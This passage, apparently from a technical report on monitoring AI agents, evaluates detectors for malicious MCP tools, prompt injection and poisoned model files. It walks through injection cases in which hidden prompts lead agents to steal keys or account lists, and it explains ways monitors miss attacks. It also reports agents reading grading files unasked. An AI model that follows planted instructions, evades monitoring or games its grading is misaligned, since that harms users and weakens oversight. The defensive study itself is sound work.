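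The marker is a more serious problem. If malicious runs contain an extra ping and harmless runs usually don't, a model can score well by learning to recognise the ping. The researchers do not report removing the markers before training, and they appear to have left them in, since the sample trace includes a ping from the tool's machine to the device it has just attacked.

ShieldNet detected three attack techniques that were left out of its training data, with F1 scores between 0.949 and 0.982. It did about as well on types of server that were not in the training data. ShieldNet may have learned general signs of an attack, but the unfamiliar attacks also sent markers, so it may instead have relied on those.

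Some evidence suggests that ShieldNet used more than the marker. A ping isn't encrypted the way web traffic is, so it would remain visible without decryption. If the model had relied on the ping alone, it should have kept passing harmless tools when the researchers turned decryption off, but it flagged most harmless tools as malicious. Deleting the markers from all the captures, then retraining and retesting the model, would test this directly.

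ShieldNet does AI-specific monitoring as well as network monitoring, although its paper also presents it as a detector that observes network behaviour instead of prompts and tool results. Its proxy decrypts the agent's requests to its model, so the event list in the sample trace includes the user's question, the names of the available tools and the tool's result (a time).

This context could be very useful, since dozens of SNMP requests are suspicious after a question about the time but might be normal after a request to check the office routers. The experiment doesn't show how much it helped, because turning off decryption hides the tool's own web traffic as well as the conversation with the model. Removing only the conversation would show how much the context helps, which matters to a company deciding whether to let a monitoring system store its employees' prompts.

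### False alarms when attacks are rare

The 95% figure comes from Safe-NID's score. A detector that flags everything has a recall of 1, and its precision equals the share of cases that are malicious. If that share is p, then:

F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

An F1 of 0.974 implies that about 95% of the benchmark's cases are malicious. Safe-NID had the same score for whole tools, so about 95% of the tools are malicious too. With so few harmless cases, false alarms hardly affect the F1 score.

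In real use, nearly all tool calls are harmless. If ten of a company's 100,000 daily tool calls were malicious, ShieldNet would probably catch all ten but also raise about 800 false alarms.

Stefan Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection in 2000. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) reports that most detectors based on machine learning still had false positive rates of around 1%, with rare exceptions near 0.1%. ShieldNet's 0.8% is typical. In the example, it would need a rate of about 0.01% to produce only one false alarm for each real one.

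*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends judging such detectors by precision and recall, and discussing how many false alarms they would produce at realistic rates of attack. Precision is a good measure when attacks are a small minority of the test cases, but in this benchmark they are the large majority. ShieldNet's precision is therefore almost perfect, and is a poor guide to how many false alarms people would have to handle in real use.

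The realistic rate is uncertain. Researchers have measured it for skills, which are packages of instructions and code that give an agent a new ability. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380 from public registries, or about 0.16%. But a single campaign can greatly raise the rate. According to *SKILLLITE* (2026), Cisco reported in March 2026 that attackers had planted more than 800 malicious skills in the ClawHub registry, about 20% of its contents.

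The next table applies ShieldNet's error rates to these figures. It assumes that ShieldNet would work as well on skills as on MCP tools, which nobody has tested.

| What ShieldNet checks | Share that is malicious | False positive rate | False alarms per real detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's captures | 95% | 0.8% | 0.0004 |
| Skills in ClawHub during the campaign | 20% | 2.2% | 0.09 |
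| Skills in the larger sample | 0.16% | 2.2% | 14 |
| Tool calls in the company example | 0.01% | 0.8% | 80 |

ShieldNet therefore looks more practical for testing new tools than for watching every call. A registry or a company could run each tool in an isolated environment and have someone investigate the few that ShieldNet flags. Fourteen false alarms for each malicious tool would be tolerable if they checked each version only once.

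With continuous monitoring, false alarms can accumulate. If each harmless call had an independent 0.8% chance of causing an alarm, about 55% of harmless tools would cause at least one within 100 calls. In practice, false alarms are probably less independent, because the same odd but harmless behaviour may trigger one every time. An analyst could then investigate the tool once and ignore later alarms of the same kind. Continuous monitoring also gives the detector many chances to catch a malicious tool that steals data on every call.

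### postmark-mcp: stolen emails sent through the normal mail service

The best-known real case left much less network evidence than the attacks in the benchmark. Companies use the Postmark service to send emails such as password resets and invoices. In September 2025, the security company Koi found that an MCP server called postmark-mcp was secretly sending an outsider a copy of every email that agents sent with it.

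The package was a copy of Postmark's official MCP server, which someone had taken from GitHub and published under the same name on npm, a public library of software packages. The first 15 versions worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16 added one line that put the outsider's address in the BCC field of every email. Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* (2025) notes that the package contained no conventional malware or disguised code.

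An agent using this tool would supply a recipient, a subject and a message, and the tool would then add the BCC address. Postmark's *Email API* shows that Postmark's reply lists the main recipient, a time, a message number and a status, but no BCC recipients. A log of the agent's tool calls would therefore contain a normal request and a normal success message.

The company's network would not have recorded much more. The tool sends each email in a single encrypted request to Postmark, connecting to the same server address the same number of times with or without a BCC. The extra field adds a few dozen bytes, far less than emails normally vary in size. Postmark's servers deliver the copy, so the company's computers never look up or contact the outsider's domain.

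| Evidence | Honest version | Version 1.0.16 | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's tool call | Recipient, subject, message | The same | Agent log |
| Domain contacted | Postmark | The same | DNS log |
| Request size | Varies with the email | A few dozen bytes more | Flow records |
| Request content | No BCC address | The outsider's address | TLS inspection |
| Delivery | The recipient | The recipient and the outsider | Postmark's records |
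| The tool's code | No BCC line | One added line | The installed package |

Traffic metadata would not have revealed the theft. Koi published the outsider's domain so that victims could search for it. That search would find nothing in a DNS log, but it would work in the mail service's records, where both Koi and Postmark told users to look. Postmark's *Messages API* lets customers search their sent messages by recipient and lists each message's BCC addresses. Postmark keeps these records for 45 days by default, so a customer who learned of the theft later might have lost the earliest ones.

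TLS inspection could have exposed the BCC address as each email left, if the tool accepted the proxy's certificate. The BCC alone would not show that the tool was malicious, because some companies deliberately send a copy of every email to an archive or a sales system. The clearest sign would be the difference between the agent's tool call, which had no BCC, and the tool's request to Postmark, which did. ShieldNet's event list could in principle contain both, but the ShieldNet paper reports no test on this package, and the benchmark's scripts mostly do much more conspicuous things.

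The scale of the theft is unclear. Koi estimated that the package was stealing 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day from 300 organisations, but called these figures guesses. Koi assumed that a fifth of the 1,500 weekly downloads led to active use. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) counts 1,643 downloads in total. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi made contact, but copies already installed would have continued to forward emails.

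### Checking the code before an agent uses it

Koi found the problem in the code, not in traffic or prompts. Its product compares new versions of packages with earlier ones, and it flagged the change in behaviour in version 1.0.16. A company could do the same by approving one version of each tool and reviewing the changes before installing an update. Koi says no traditional security tool would have caught the change, but it sells the alternative and gives no false positive rate.

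ThaiCERT dates the package's first upload to September 15 and its malicious version to September 17. If those dates are right, its 15 harmless versions appeared within about two days, not over the months of trusted use that Koi's account suggests. In that case, an even simpler rule, refusing packages less than a month old, would have protected a company without anyone reading the code. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, listed the package as malicious on September 26.

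Automatic scanners can check code on a larger scale, but they make many mistakes. Hu and colleagues tested six scanners on 5,727 real tools into which they had inserted harmful functions, and on harmless tools from 1,147 code repositories. VirusTotal, which combines many antivirus products, missed almost all the malicious tools. Treating a tool as malicious if any of the six scanners flagged it would have caught about 92% of the malicious tools, but it would also have flagged about 66% of the harmless repositories.

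The results for Cisco's MCP scanner depended heavily on what it read. In that test, it analysed the tools' code and caught on average about 37% of the altered tools, while flagging fewer than 1% of the harmless repositories. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) ran the scanner in a mode that read only the tools' names and descriptions. In that mode, the scanner caught 15.9% of the sessions with a tampered MCP server, with a false positive rate of 16.3%, so its alarms were no better than chance.

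Scanning can still find malicious packages that registries have missed. *MalSkills* (2026) describes a scan of a large collection of skills from seven registries. The scanner flagged 620 skills, and the researchers confirmed by hand that 400 of them were malicious. Of these, 262 came from three registries that already had security checks. Almost 90% of the confirmed skills were built to steal data.

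A customer can't scan the code of a tool that runs on the supplier's servers. ShieldNet would not help either, because any harmful connections would start from the supplier's network, as they did from OpenAI's in ShadowLeak.

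## The RAS-Eval experiment: detecting manipulated tool calls with and without their content

A malicious tool can do harm while its inputs and outputs look normal, as in the ShieldNet benchmark. In other attacks, the attacker changes the inputs or outputs themselves. For example, an agent might call the right tool with the wrong file name, or receive a false answer and act on it. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) tests whether a detector can recognise such sessions from the record of tool calls, and how much worse it does without the content of those calls.

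The tasks and attacks come from *RAS-Eval* (Fu, Yuan and Wang, 2025), a benchmark of 80 tasks such as checking a calendar, searching the web or querying a database. Each attack replaces the arguments the agent sends to a tool, the output the tool returns, or both. Zavrak used 605 normal sessions and 3,797 attacked ones, all in MCP format. About 82% of the attacks changed both arguments and output, 11% only the output and 7% only the arguments.

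### What the detector receives

In Zavrak's example session, the agent makes two tool calls. It reads a file of sensitive data with read_file, then sends the data out with send_email. The detector represents the session as a graph in which each tool call is a point. Lines join consecutive calls, and also calls where text from one tool's response reappears in a later call's arguments, as the file's text would in the email.

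Suppose that in a separate, harmless session, the same agent reads a delivery schedule and emails it to a supplier. Both sessions have the same graph, so the detector can distinguish them only by the features attached to each call.

| Feature | From read_file | From send_email | Difference in the harmless session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool name | read_file | send_email | None |
| Argument hash | A number computed from the file path | A number computed from the recipient and message | Different numbers, which carry no meaning |
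| Response length | Length of the file | Length of the confirmation | Only that the files may differ in length |
| Argument text | The file path | The recipient and message | A different file, recipient and message |
| Response text | The sensitive data | The confirmation | A delivery schedule instead of sensitive data |

The first three features are metadata. Changing one character of the arguments produces an unrelated hash, so comparing hashes can show that two calls probably had identical arguments but not that they had similar ones. The last two features are content. A small language model converts the start of each text into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.

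This metadata comes from a log of tool calls, unlike the traffic metadata in the ANT experiment. Zavrak's metadata results therefore apply to logs without content and don't show what a network monitor could detect.

### Results on unfamiliar tasks

Zavrak trained the detectors on 70% of the tasks, used 10% to decide when to stop training, and tested on the remaining 20%.

| What the detector read | Type of classifier | AUROC |
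|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Graph neural network | 0.640 |
| Content | Graph neural network (same design) | 0.891 |
| Content | Neural network without the graph | 0.896 |
| Content | Best graph neural network | 0.917 |
| Content | XGBoost (decision trees) | 0.975 |

The metadata detector ranked an attacked session above a normal one only 64% of the time. Reading the arguments and responses raised this to 89%, and XGBoost reached 97.5%.

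XGBoost combines many decision trees, each of which sorts sessions by a series of yes-or-no questions about their features. For each session, it received only the average and maximum of each embedding number, not the order of the calls or the links between them. It still beat the graph networks, so most of the useful evidence was probably in the text of individual calls. XGBoost caught 93% of the attacked sessions and flagged 7% of the normal ones.

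The metadata figure is imprecise because each test included only 16 tasks. Its standard deviation was 0.106 over three repeats with different test tasks, but the improvement from adding content was more than twice that.

Some attacks remained hard to detect even when the detector had the content of the tool calls. In one test, a graph network caught 87% of the attacks that changed both inputs and outputs and 82% of those that changed only outputs, but 37% of the 57 that changed only inputs. Zavrak explains that replacing one file path with another changes the text very little and can look like normal variation.

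### Why random test splits gave 0.898

When Zavrak instead split the sessions at random, the AUROC for metadata rose from 0.640 to 0.898. A random split puts sessions from the same task in both the training and test data, so the detector can identify a task by its tools and learn how often sessions of that task were attacks.

This shortcut works well on RAS-Eval because some tasks have many more attacks than others. Fu and colleagues wrote two sets of attack content for each tool and combined them in every possible way, so a task that uses n tools can have up to 2²ⁿ − 1 attacks, which is 3 for one tool and 63 for three. But each task has at most eight normal sessions, one from each of eight language models. A detector could therefore be right 89% of the time on a three-tool task with all 71 sessions by always answering "attacked", and 73% of the time on a one-tool task by always answering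 "normal".

The content detector gained less from the random split, rising from 0.891 to 0.992.

### What else the detector may have learned

Even on new tasks, the detector may partly be recognising the benchmark's stock text, because Fu and colleagues used the same attack content for a tool wherever it appeared. A new task with a familiar tool could therefore contain a false answer that the detector had already seen in training. Keeping some of the attack texts out of training would test for this, but Zavrak does not report such a test.

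The normal sessions also came from agents running on eight language models, while all the attacks ran on one, GLM-4-Flash. Zavrak found that metadata did not reveal which model ran a session, but acknowledges that the text might. A fair comparison would use only GLM-4-Flash sessions, but too few of those are normal. The input-only attacks ran on GLM-4-Flash too, so a detector that relied on that model's style should have caught them. The weak result on those attacks suggests that style was not the main clue, at least for the graph network.

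Zavrak's second dataset, ATBench, has 502 normal and 497 attacked sessions with 2,084 different tools. A random forest, another method based on decision trees, had the best AUROC on this dataset, 0.784. It caught 61% of the attacks and flagged 21% of the normal sessions. Zavrak attributes the lower score to shorter sessions and subtler attacks, though less repetition may also have contributed. Pooling the two datasets with a third source raised the AUROC to 0.986, but the third source contained only normal sessions, so the detector could have learned to recognise where a session came from.

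Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, show that such shortcuts can mislead. They trained detectors on AgentDrift, a synthetic set of agent sessions, and tested them on recorded sessions from AgentDojo, a common benchmark for indirect prompt injection. A simple text classifier had an AUROC of 0.999 on AgentDrift but 0.520 on AgentDojo. The other detectors trained on AgentDrift also did no better than chance on AgentDojo.

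The same text classifier reached 0.996 when trained on AgentDojo instead. But five fixed attack phrases appeared in 99.6% of the hijacked AgentDojo sessions and in none of the normal ones. The classifier had mostly learned to find those phrases, which a real attacker has no reason to use.

Installing new tools can also cause more false alarms in a detector that relies on tool names. Abbasi and colleagues tested a neural network that used the sequence of tool names and some general features, such as the number of calls. With familiar tools, it flagged 4.5% of harmless sessions. When they hid all the names to imitate a completely new set of tools, it flagged 73.7% at the same threshold. Hiding some names during training largely prevented this increase.

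### Monitors that judge the agent's actions

A monitor can also be a general language model asked whether an agent is misbehaving, rather than a classifier trained on labelled sessions. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compared 14 language-model monitors with three versions of ready-made safety classifiers.

Their benchmark contains about 6,200 transcripts and covers two kinds of misuse. In one, a user splits a harmful request into steps that each look innocent. The other is indirect prompt injection, with 2,828 transcripts that begin with recorded AgentDojo sessions. The agent follows the planted instruction in 1,881 of these, and ignores it and finishes the user's task in the other 947. Gemma 4, an open model from Google, wrote the rest of each transcript, including the tools' responses.

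The next table gives results on the injection transcripts. The first four monitors also used Gemma 4. "Caught" is each monitor's highest recall while flagging at most 10% of the harmless transcripts. "Caught in time" uses a separately chosen threshold and counts only transcripts where the first alarm came between the agent's decision to follow the instruction and the tool call that carried it out.

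| What the monitor read | What it judged | AUROC | Caught | Caught in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation so far | The overall intent of the tasks | 0.521 | No usable threshold | No usable threshold |
| The agent's latest message | The action in that message | 0.921 | 81.5% | 62.4% |
| The whole conversation so far | The agent's latest action | 0.985 | 99.7% | 94.9% |
| Quotes that the model had picked from the conversation | How suspicious the agent was | 0.990 | 99.5% | 90.0% |
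| The whole conversation so far (Llama Guard 4) | Standard categories of harmful content | 0.803 | 49.1% | 29.0% |
| The whole conversation so far (Qwen3Guard) | Its own categories of harmful content | 0.634 | 24.2% | 21.3% |

The first and third monitors read the same conversation. The main difference was that the first judged the whole conversation, while the third judged the agent's latest action. Every transcript contains a planted instruction, even when the agent ignores it, so a monitor judging the whole conversation finds something malicious in the harmless transcripts too. The first monitor could not flag any attacks without also flagging at least 63% of the harmless transcripts. The third had to decide whether the agent was carrying out the planted instruction.

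The first monitor might be more useful in practice than its score suggests. A security team may want an alarm when someone plants an instruction, even if the agent ignores it. The benchmark counts that alarm as false because it tests for harmful behaviour, not attempted attacks. An organisation that wants to detect both would need a separate alarm for each.

Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard did poorly for another reason. They check for categories of harmful content, none of which covers an agent following an instruction that its user never gave. A tool call that sends a file to an unfamiliar address, for example, may contain no harmful content. Giving Llama Guard 4 the benchmark's list of forbidden behaviour raised its recall only to 52%.

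Judging the latest action also worked with other models, but small ones did much worse. Across four sizes of Qwen3.5, recall rose from 46% with 2 billion parameters to 73% with 4 billion, 88% with 9 billion and 99.8% with 27 billion. GPT-5.6 Luna, a commercial model, reached 97%.

Real attacks may be harder to catch than these. In most of the harmful transcripts, the agent says what it is about to do for the attacker before calling a tool, partly because the researchers required the transcript to show a clear decision. An agent that called the tool without comment would leave less text to judge. All the injections also came from one type of AgentDojo attack.

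### Detecting an attack before the tool runs

Zavrak's detector needs the complete session, so it can help an investigator but can't stop the agent from sending an email. The monitors that Pramod and colleagues tested score each step as it happens, so an alarm can prevent harm if the application waits for the score before running the tool.

The timing was worse for harmful requests that a user had split into steps. The monitor that judged the latest action caught 94% of them, but its first alarm fell in the right period for only 43%. Most of the other alarms came early, often while the agent was preparing something not yet harmful, such as a draft. Blocking at that point might sometimes be reasonable, but it would interrupt legitimate work.

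In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to check each tool call before it runs. They created pairs of safe and unsafe sessions with the same history but a different action at the risky step, so the model had to learn from the action itself. On AgentDojo and a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, the model reduced the average success rate of attacks by 77.3%, while the agents' average score for useful work fell by 2.8 points.

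### False alarms

Like the ShieldNet benchmark, RAS-Eval consists mostly of attacks (86% of its sessions), so it is a poor guide to how many false alarms a detector would raise in practice. Abbasi and colleagues reviewed eleven evaluations of similar detectors and found that attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. None of the eleven tested how the results would change if attacks were rarer.

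They also tested AlignmentCheck, Meta's monitor, which asks a language model whether each action serves a goal that the user did not set. It receives the user's request and the agent's tool calls but not the tools' outputs, so its input never includes the planted instruction. Unlike the trained detectors, it worked on AgentDojo, with an AUROC of 0.93. However, Meta had evaluated the monitor on AgentDojo, so the result may be better than it would be elsewhere.

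The table below applies the measured error rates to 10,000 sessions, of which 200 (2%) are attacks.

| Detector | Where the rates come from | Attacks caught (of 200) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost on content | RAS-Eval | 185 | About 700 |
| Random forest on content | ATBench | 123 | About 2,070 |
| Gemma 4, judging the latest action | Pramod and colleagues' injection transcripts | 199 | Up to 980 |
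| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 | AgentDojo | 180 | About 1,700 |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDojo | 177 | About 370 |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDrift | 175 | About 3,070 |

The test sessions differ between rows, so the table can't be used to rank the detectors. The last two rows use the same monitor and model, but one has about eight times as many false alarms as the other, partly because AgentDrift includes harmless sessions designed to look suspicious.

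A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms, but many monitors' scores don't allow one. Pramod and colleagues' monitors score transcripts from 1 to 10, and some gave many harmless transcripts the top score. When the researchers lowered the limit on false positives from 10% to 2%, five of the six main combinations of monitor and attack type on Gemma 4 had no usable threshold.

Abbasi and colleagues advise security teams to check a detector's threshold on their own traffic before trusting its alarms. A team can measure the false positive rate by reviewing a sample of flagged sessions, but it may have too few real attacks to measure recall.

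## AgentSight and AgentLoupe: linking an agent's prompts to its actions on the host

The detectors tested on RAS-Eval and AgentDojo all work from records of what the agent and its tools exchanged. When a tool call runs a script, such a record contains the script's name and output, but not what the script did. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a citation-checking skill that someone has tampered with. One added line tells the agent to run a script before it reports its results. The script uploads the user's private SSH keys, which give access to other computers, and then checks the citations as expected. The agent's log contains one command that finished successfully, while the operating system's log shows a program opening a private key and connecting to an outside server.

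The system log shows the upload but not whether the user had asked for it, and the upload is missing from the agent's log. To explain the theft, an investigator needs to know which response from the model led to which action on the computer.

Some agents can record part of the link between prompts and actions themselves. Anthropic's Claude Code has an optional tracing feature that connects each user prompt to the model requests and tool calls it triggers. Claude Code can also pass the trace ID to the shell commands it runs, but according to Anthropic, a command's own activity joins the trace only if the command reports it in the same format. A malicious script's activity would therefore probably be missing from the trace. AgentSight and AgentLoupe, two research tools, are designed to record the whole link from outside the agent.

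### How eBPF works

Both tools use eBPF, which runs small programs inside the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. An ordinary program must make a system call, a request to the kernel, to open a file, start another program or connect to a server. A monitor in the kernel can therefore record these actions whichever program performs them.

An eBPF program runs whenever the computer reaches a chosen point, or hook. The hook can be a system call or a function inside an ordinary application. The program can store information between events in tables called maps. According to *eBPF Documentation*, before the program runs, the kernel checks that it will always finish and won't access memory it shouldn't. This check makes the program safe to run but doesn't assess its purpose. Loading an eBPF program normally requires administrator rights, so untrusted software can't add its own hooks.

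### How AgentSight joins the two records

AgentSight (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) places one set of hooks in the library that encrypts the agent's web traffic. The agent gives this library each prompt and gets back each response as plain text, so the hooks can copy both without a proxy or a special certificate.

A second set of hooks, in the kernel, records the programs, files and connections that the agent uses. It also follows every program the agent starts, and every program those start in turn. AgentSight then uses three clues to match these actions to the model's responses:

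- **Descent:** the agent started the program, directly or through other programs.
- **Timing:** the action came shortly after a response, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- **Matching text:** a file name, web address or command in the response also appears in the system call.

Finally, AgentSight gives the combined record to a second language model and asks it to look for problems as a security analyst would.

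In the main security test, a user asked a coding agent to download and build a project. The project's instructions sent the agent to a web page with a hidden prompt, which made the agent read the computer's list of user accounts and send the list to an outside server. The prompt presented this as a necessary build step. AgentSight recorded 521 events, from the page request to the upload, and merged them into 37. The second model gave a high-confidence attack score because the agent's actions didn't fit its stated goal.

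That was a single demonstration, and Zheng, Yu and colleagues give no recall or false positive rate. Their other two case studies were about reliability. In one, an agent kept repeating the same failed web search. In the other, six coding agents delayed one another by locking shared files. The record of that second case still contained 3,153 events after merging, so a busy team of agents can produce far more than an analyst could read line by line.

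### What AgentLoupe changes

AgentSight's clues fail when an action happens much later. Suppose an agent writes a script and adds it to the computer's scheduler, which runs it an hour later. The agent didn't start the scheduler, and an hour is far outside the timing window. Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, address this by giving each independent prompt a number and passing that number along inside the kernel:

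1. A hook in the encryption library recognises a new prompt and gives a number to the part of the agent that sent it.
2. Any process that the agent starts inherits the number.
3. When a numbered process writes a file, AgentLoupe attaches the number to the file.
4. If another process later opens or runs that file, it receives the number too.
5. AgentLoupe also attaches the number to network connections and includes it in every event it records.

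In the scheduler example, the script carries the number from the agent to the scheduler, so AgentLoupe doesn't have to infer the connection from timing.

Bao and colleagues tested two attacks. In the first, an agent scheduled a script that would give an attacker remote control of the computer. AgentLoupe produced 165 log entries and traced the later network connection back to the user request behind the script. In the second, an agent wrote an instruction into AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions for coding agents. A separate session later read the file and ran a planted command, which only printed a message. AgentLoupe linked the two sessions through the file. In both cases, a language model reviewed the record and rated the threat 5, the highest level mentioned in the results, with confidence of 0.95 and 0.90.

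AgentLoupe's accuracy is still unknown because Bao and colleagues haven't measured how often the numbers spread too far or get lost. They argue that AgentSight would miss both attacks because of its design, but leave a direct comparison for future work.

Numbers that spread too far could make the record useless. For example, a backup program that reads a file the agent wrote may receive the agent's number, even though no prompt asked for a backup. AgentLoupe limits this by starting a new number for each independent prompt and recording any link to the old one. But the number still shows only a path from a prompt to an action, which doesn't prove that the prompt caused the action.

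*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that tracking through files works reliably when the path is known. It describes a similar tracker that doesn't read prompts. The tracker found every expected link in all 120 runs of one prepared chain of actions, with 30 runs in each of four configurations. The test did not measure how many false links the tracker might create in ordinary use. Agent-Warden also loses its file labels when the computer restarts. AgentLoupe keeps its numbers in memory, in eBPF maps, so it would probably have the same problem with a scheduled script that runs after a restart.

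### The cost in speed

Both teams measured how much monitoring slowed Claude Code on three kinds of task. Bao and colleagues also ran AgentSight, so the measurements in the last two columns come from the same computer.

| Task | AgentSight, original test | AgentSight, AgentLoupe's test | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
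| Compiling code | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7.7% |
| Average | 2.9% | 2.9% | 6.7% |

These figures are rough because they average only three runs per task in the original test and five in the other. An agent may take a different number of steps each run, which can change the running time more than monitoring does. When Bühler and colleagues tested their own monitoring tools, the median running time was shorter with monitoring in 8 of 12 comparisons. The delay is probably small enough for most office work, though AgentLoupe's tracking seems to add to it.

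### One attack from planted text to outgoing connection

Suppose a developer asks an agent to build a project. The agent reads a setup page with a planted instruction to run a "compatibility check" script from the project. The script reads the developer's private key and sends it to a stranger's server. The table shows what each monitor would record if it worked as designed. The prompt monitor reads prompts, responses and tool calls, and the network monitor doesn't decrypt traffic.

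| Event | Network monitor | Prompt monitor | AgentSight or AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer asks for a build | An encrypted connection to the model provider | The request | The request |
| The agent downloads the setup page | The site's domain and the amount of data | The tool call | The tool call and the connection |
| The page's text enters the next prompt | More encrypted traffic to the provider | The planted instruction | The planted instruction |
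| The model responds with a command to run the script | An encrypted reply | The command | The command |
| A shell starts the script | Nothing | Nothing beyond the command | The new process and the program that started it |
| The script opens the private key | Nothing | Nothing | The file's name and the process that opened it |
| The script connects to the stranger's server | The server's address, the time and the amount of data | Nothing | The server's address and the process that connected |
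| The script reports "check passed" to the agent | More encrypted traffic to the provider | The message | The message |

The network monitor could raise an alert about an unfamiliar server, but an analyst would have to find out which program contacted it and why. The prompt monitor might catch the planted instruction, but if it misclassifies the instruction as an ordinary build step, it has no record of the theft that follows.

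AgentSight could match the command to the shell because the script's name appears in both and the shell starts soon after the response. It could then link the file and the connection to the shell through process ancestry. AgentLoupe would use the prompt's number for all of these links. With either tool, an analyst could trace the strange connection back to the setup page.

The record shows that the script opened the key and then contacted the server, but the system calls alone don't prove that the script uploaded the key. The record also links the command to a whole exchange with the model, including the developer's request and everything the agent has read, so someone still has to work out which passage led to the command.

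### Where the method works

Both tools require the organisation to control the computer where the agent runs, so neither could help a customer investigate an attack like ShadowLeak, which happened on OpenAI's servers. If the agent runs in a virtual machine on an employee's laptop, the monitor would have to run inside the virtual machine, because it has its own kernel.

AgentSight's live recording needs Linux and administrator rights, but many employees use Windows or macOS. Commercial products are starting to cover those systems. CrowdStrike (2026) introduced Falcon Guardian on September 1. Verdict reports that CrowdStrike's software finds agents on Windows and macOS and traces prompts and tool calls to later system actions.

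The tool also needs an encryption library that it can hook. This was easy with early versions of Claude Code, which used a shared library with labelled functions. A later version had its own copy of the library built in, with the function names removed. *Reverse Engineering Claude Code's SSL Traffic with eBPF* (eunomia-dev, 2026) describes how AgentSight's standard hook then captured nothing. AgentSight's developers had to find the functions by their machine-code patterns.

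AgentSight now handles Claude Code automatically but can't trace the Cursor code editor this way, according to the tool's documentation, eunomia-bpf's *AgentSight*. For Cursor, it reads session files that the application itself saves, so the record isn't independent of the agent. An update to any agent could break the hook again, so a security team should set an alert for an agent that starts programs but appears to have sent no prompts.

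The recordings need protection because they can include prompts, responses, file paths and request headers, and a header may contain the agent's access key. By default, AgentSight's record command saves them to a database in the folder it is run from, which may be the agent's working folder. An organisation should move the database somewhere the agent can't read it.

### Judging the record

AgentSight and AgentLoupe both leave the final judgement to a language model. Bühler and colleagues argue that the model can miss details, gives inconsistent answers and may be misled by text planted in the record. Their tool, AgentSpy, applies fixed rules to system calls, such as a ban on reading private keys or contacting servers outside an approved list.

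They tested these rules with five kinds of attack hidden in skills, running each one five times. The agent carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 runs, and the rules caught 14 of the 18. The rules raised no false alarms in the other seven runs or in 25 runs without an attack, though with so few runs the actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 9%. Rules like these can therefore detect many attacks without reading any prompts, at least when the agent has a narrow task and the rules suit it.

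In all four missed attacks, a script added an outside address to the project's settings as a place to send code, but the agent never sent anything there. Developers often add such addresses for good reasons, so a general ban would cause false alarms. A judge with the linked record could check whether the developer had asked for the change.

But agents sometimes take actions that nobody asked for even when they haven't been attacked. Bühler and colleagues also reviewed 88 sets of three runs in which the agent completed its task correctly every time. In 16 of the sets (18%), at least one run included activity unrelated to the task, such as using an irrelevant online service or reading the files used to grade the work. A judge that treated every unexplained action as a sign of prompt injection would raise many false alarms.

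## Poisoned models and malicious model files

The EchoLeak attack came through an email, and the postmark-mcp attack came through a tool. An attack can also come through the model itself. Many organisations download models from public sites such as Hugging Face, where anyone can publish one, and run them on their own machines.

A language model consists of weights and the code that runs them, and Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes two ways to tamper with one. An attacker can put malware in the code or the model files, so that it runs when someone loads the model, or poison the weights during training. Malware scanners can look for malicious code, but they cannot detect poisoned weights, which are only numbers.

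### A fake OpenAI model that stole passwords

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text (The Hacker News, 2026). A fake version soon appeared on Hugging Face as Open-OSS/privacy-filter. The security company HiddenLayer found it on May 7 and published a detailed analysis, *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). The fake page copied OpenAI's description almost word for word but told users to run a script after downloading the files.

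The page became the top trending entry on Hugging Face, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. All but ten of the accounts that liked the page had names that followed one of two machine-generated patterns, so the download count is a poor measure of how many people the attack affected. Hugging Face has removed the page.

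The script appeared to load a model while it fetched a command from a public text-sharing site. The attacker could therefore change the command without editing the files on Hugging Face. On Windows, the command led to an information stealer, a program that collects saved passwords, browser cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and screenshots. On Linux and macOS, it failed without an error message.

The table shows what two kinds of monitor could have recorded on a Windows computer. PowerShell is a Windows tool for running commands.

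| Step | Network monitor without decryption | Host telemetry |
|---|---|---|
| The user downloads the files | A connection to Hugging Face | The new files, including the script |
| The script fetches its command | A lookup of the text-sharing site | Python connecting to that site |
| The command downloads more programs | A lookup of a domain that imitates a blockchain service | Python starting PowerShell in a hidden window |
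| The programs prepare the computer | Nothing | New exceptions in Microsoft's antivirus software; a scheduled task with a name like the Edge browser's updater, deleted seconds later |
| The stealer sends out the data | A connection to an unfamiliar domain and the size of the upload | An unknown program reading browser password files and connecting to the internet |

Only the first step looks routine. Software that loads a model doesn't need to open a hidden PowerShell window or change the antivirus settings, so a host monitor could have raised an alarm at several points. However, the stealer also tried to disable two Windows features that security products use to observe programs. If it succeeded, the host monitor might have stopped recording just before the theft, while a sensor elsewhere on the network would have continued.

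TLS inspection would have helped too. The script turned off certificate checks for its first request, so it would have accepted a company proxy's certificate, and the proxy could have read the command.

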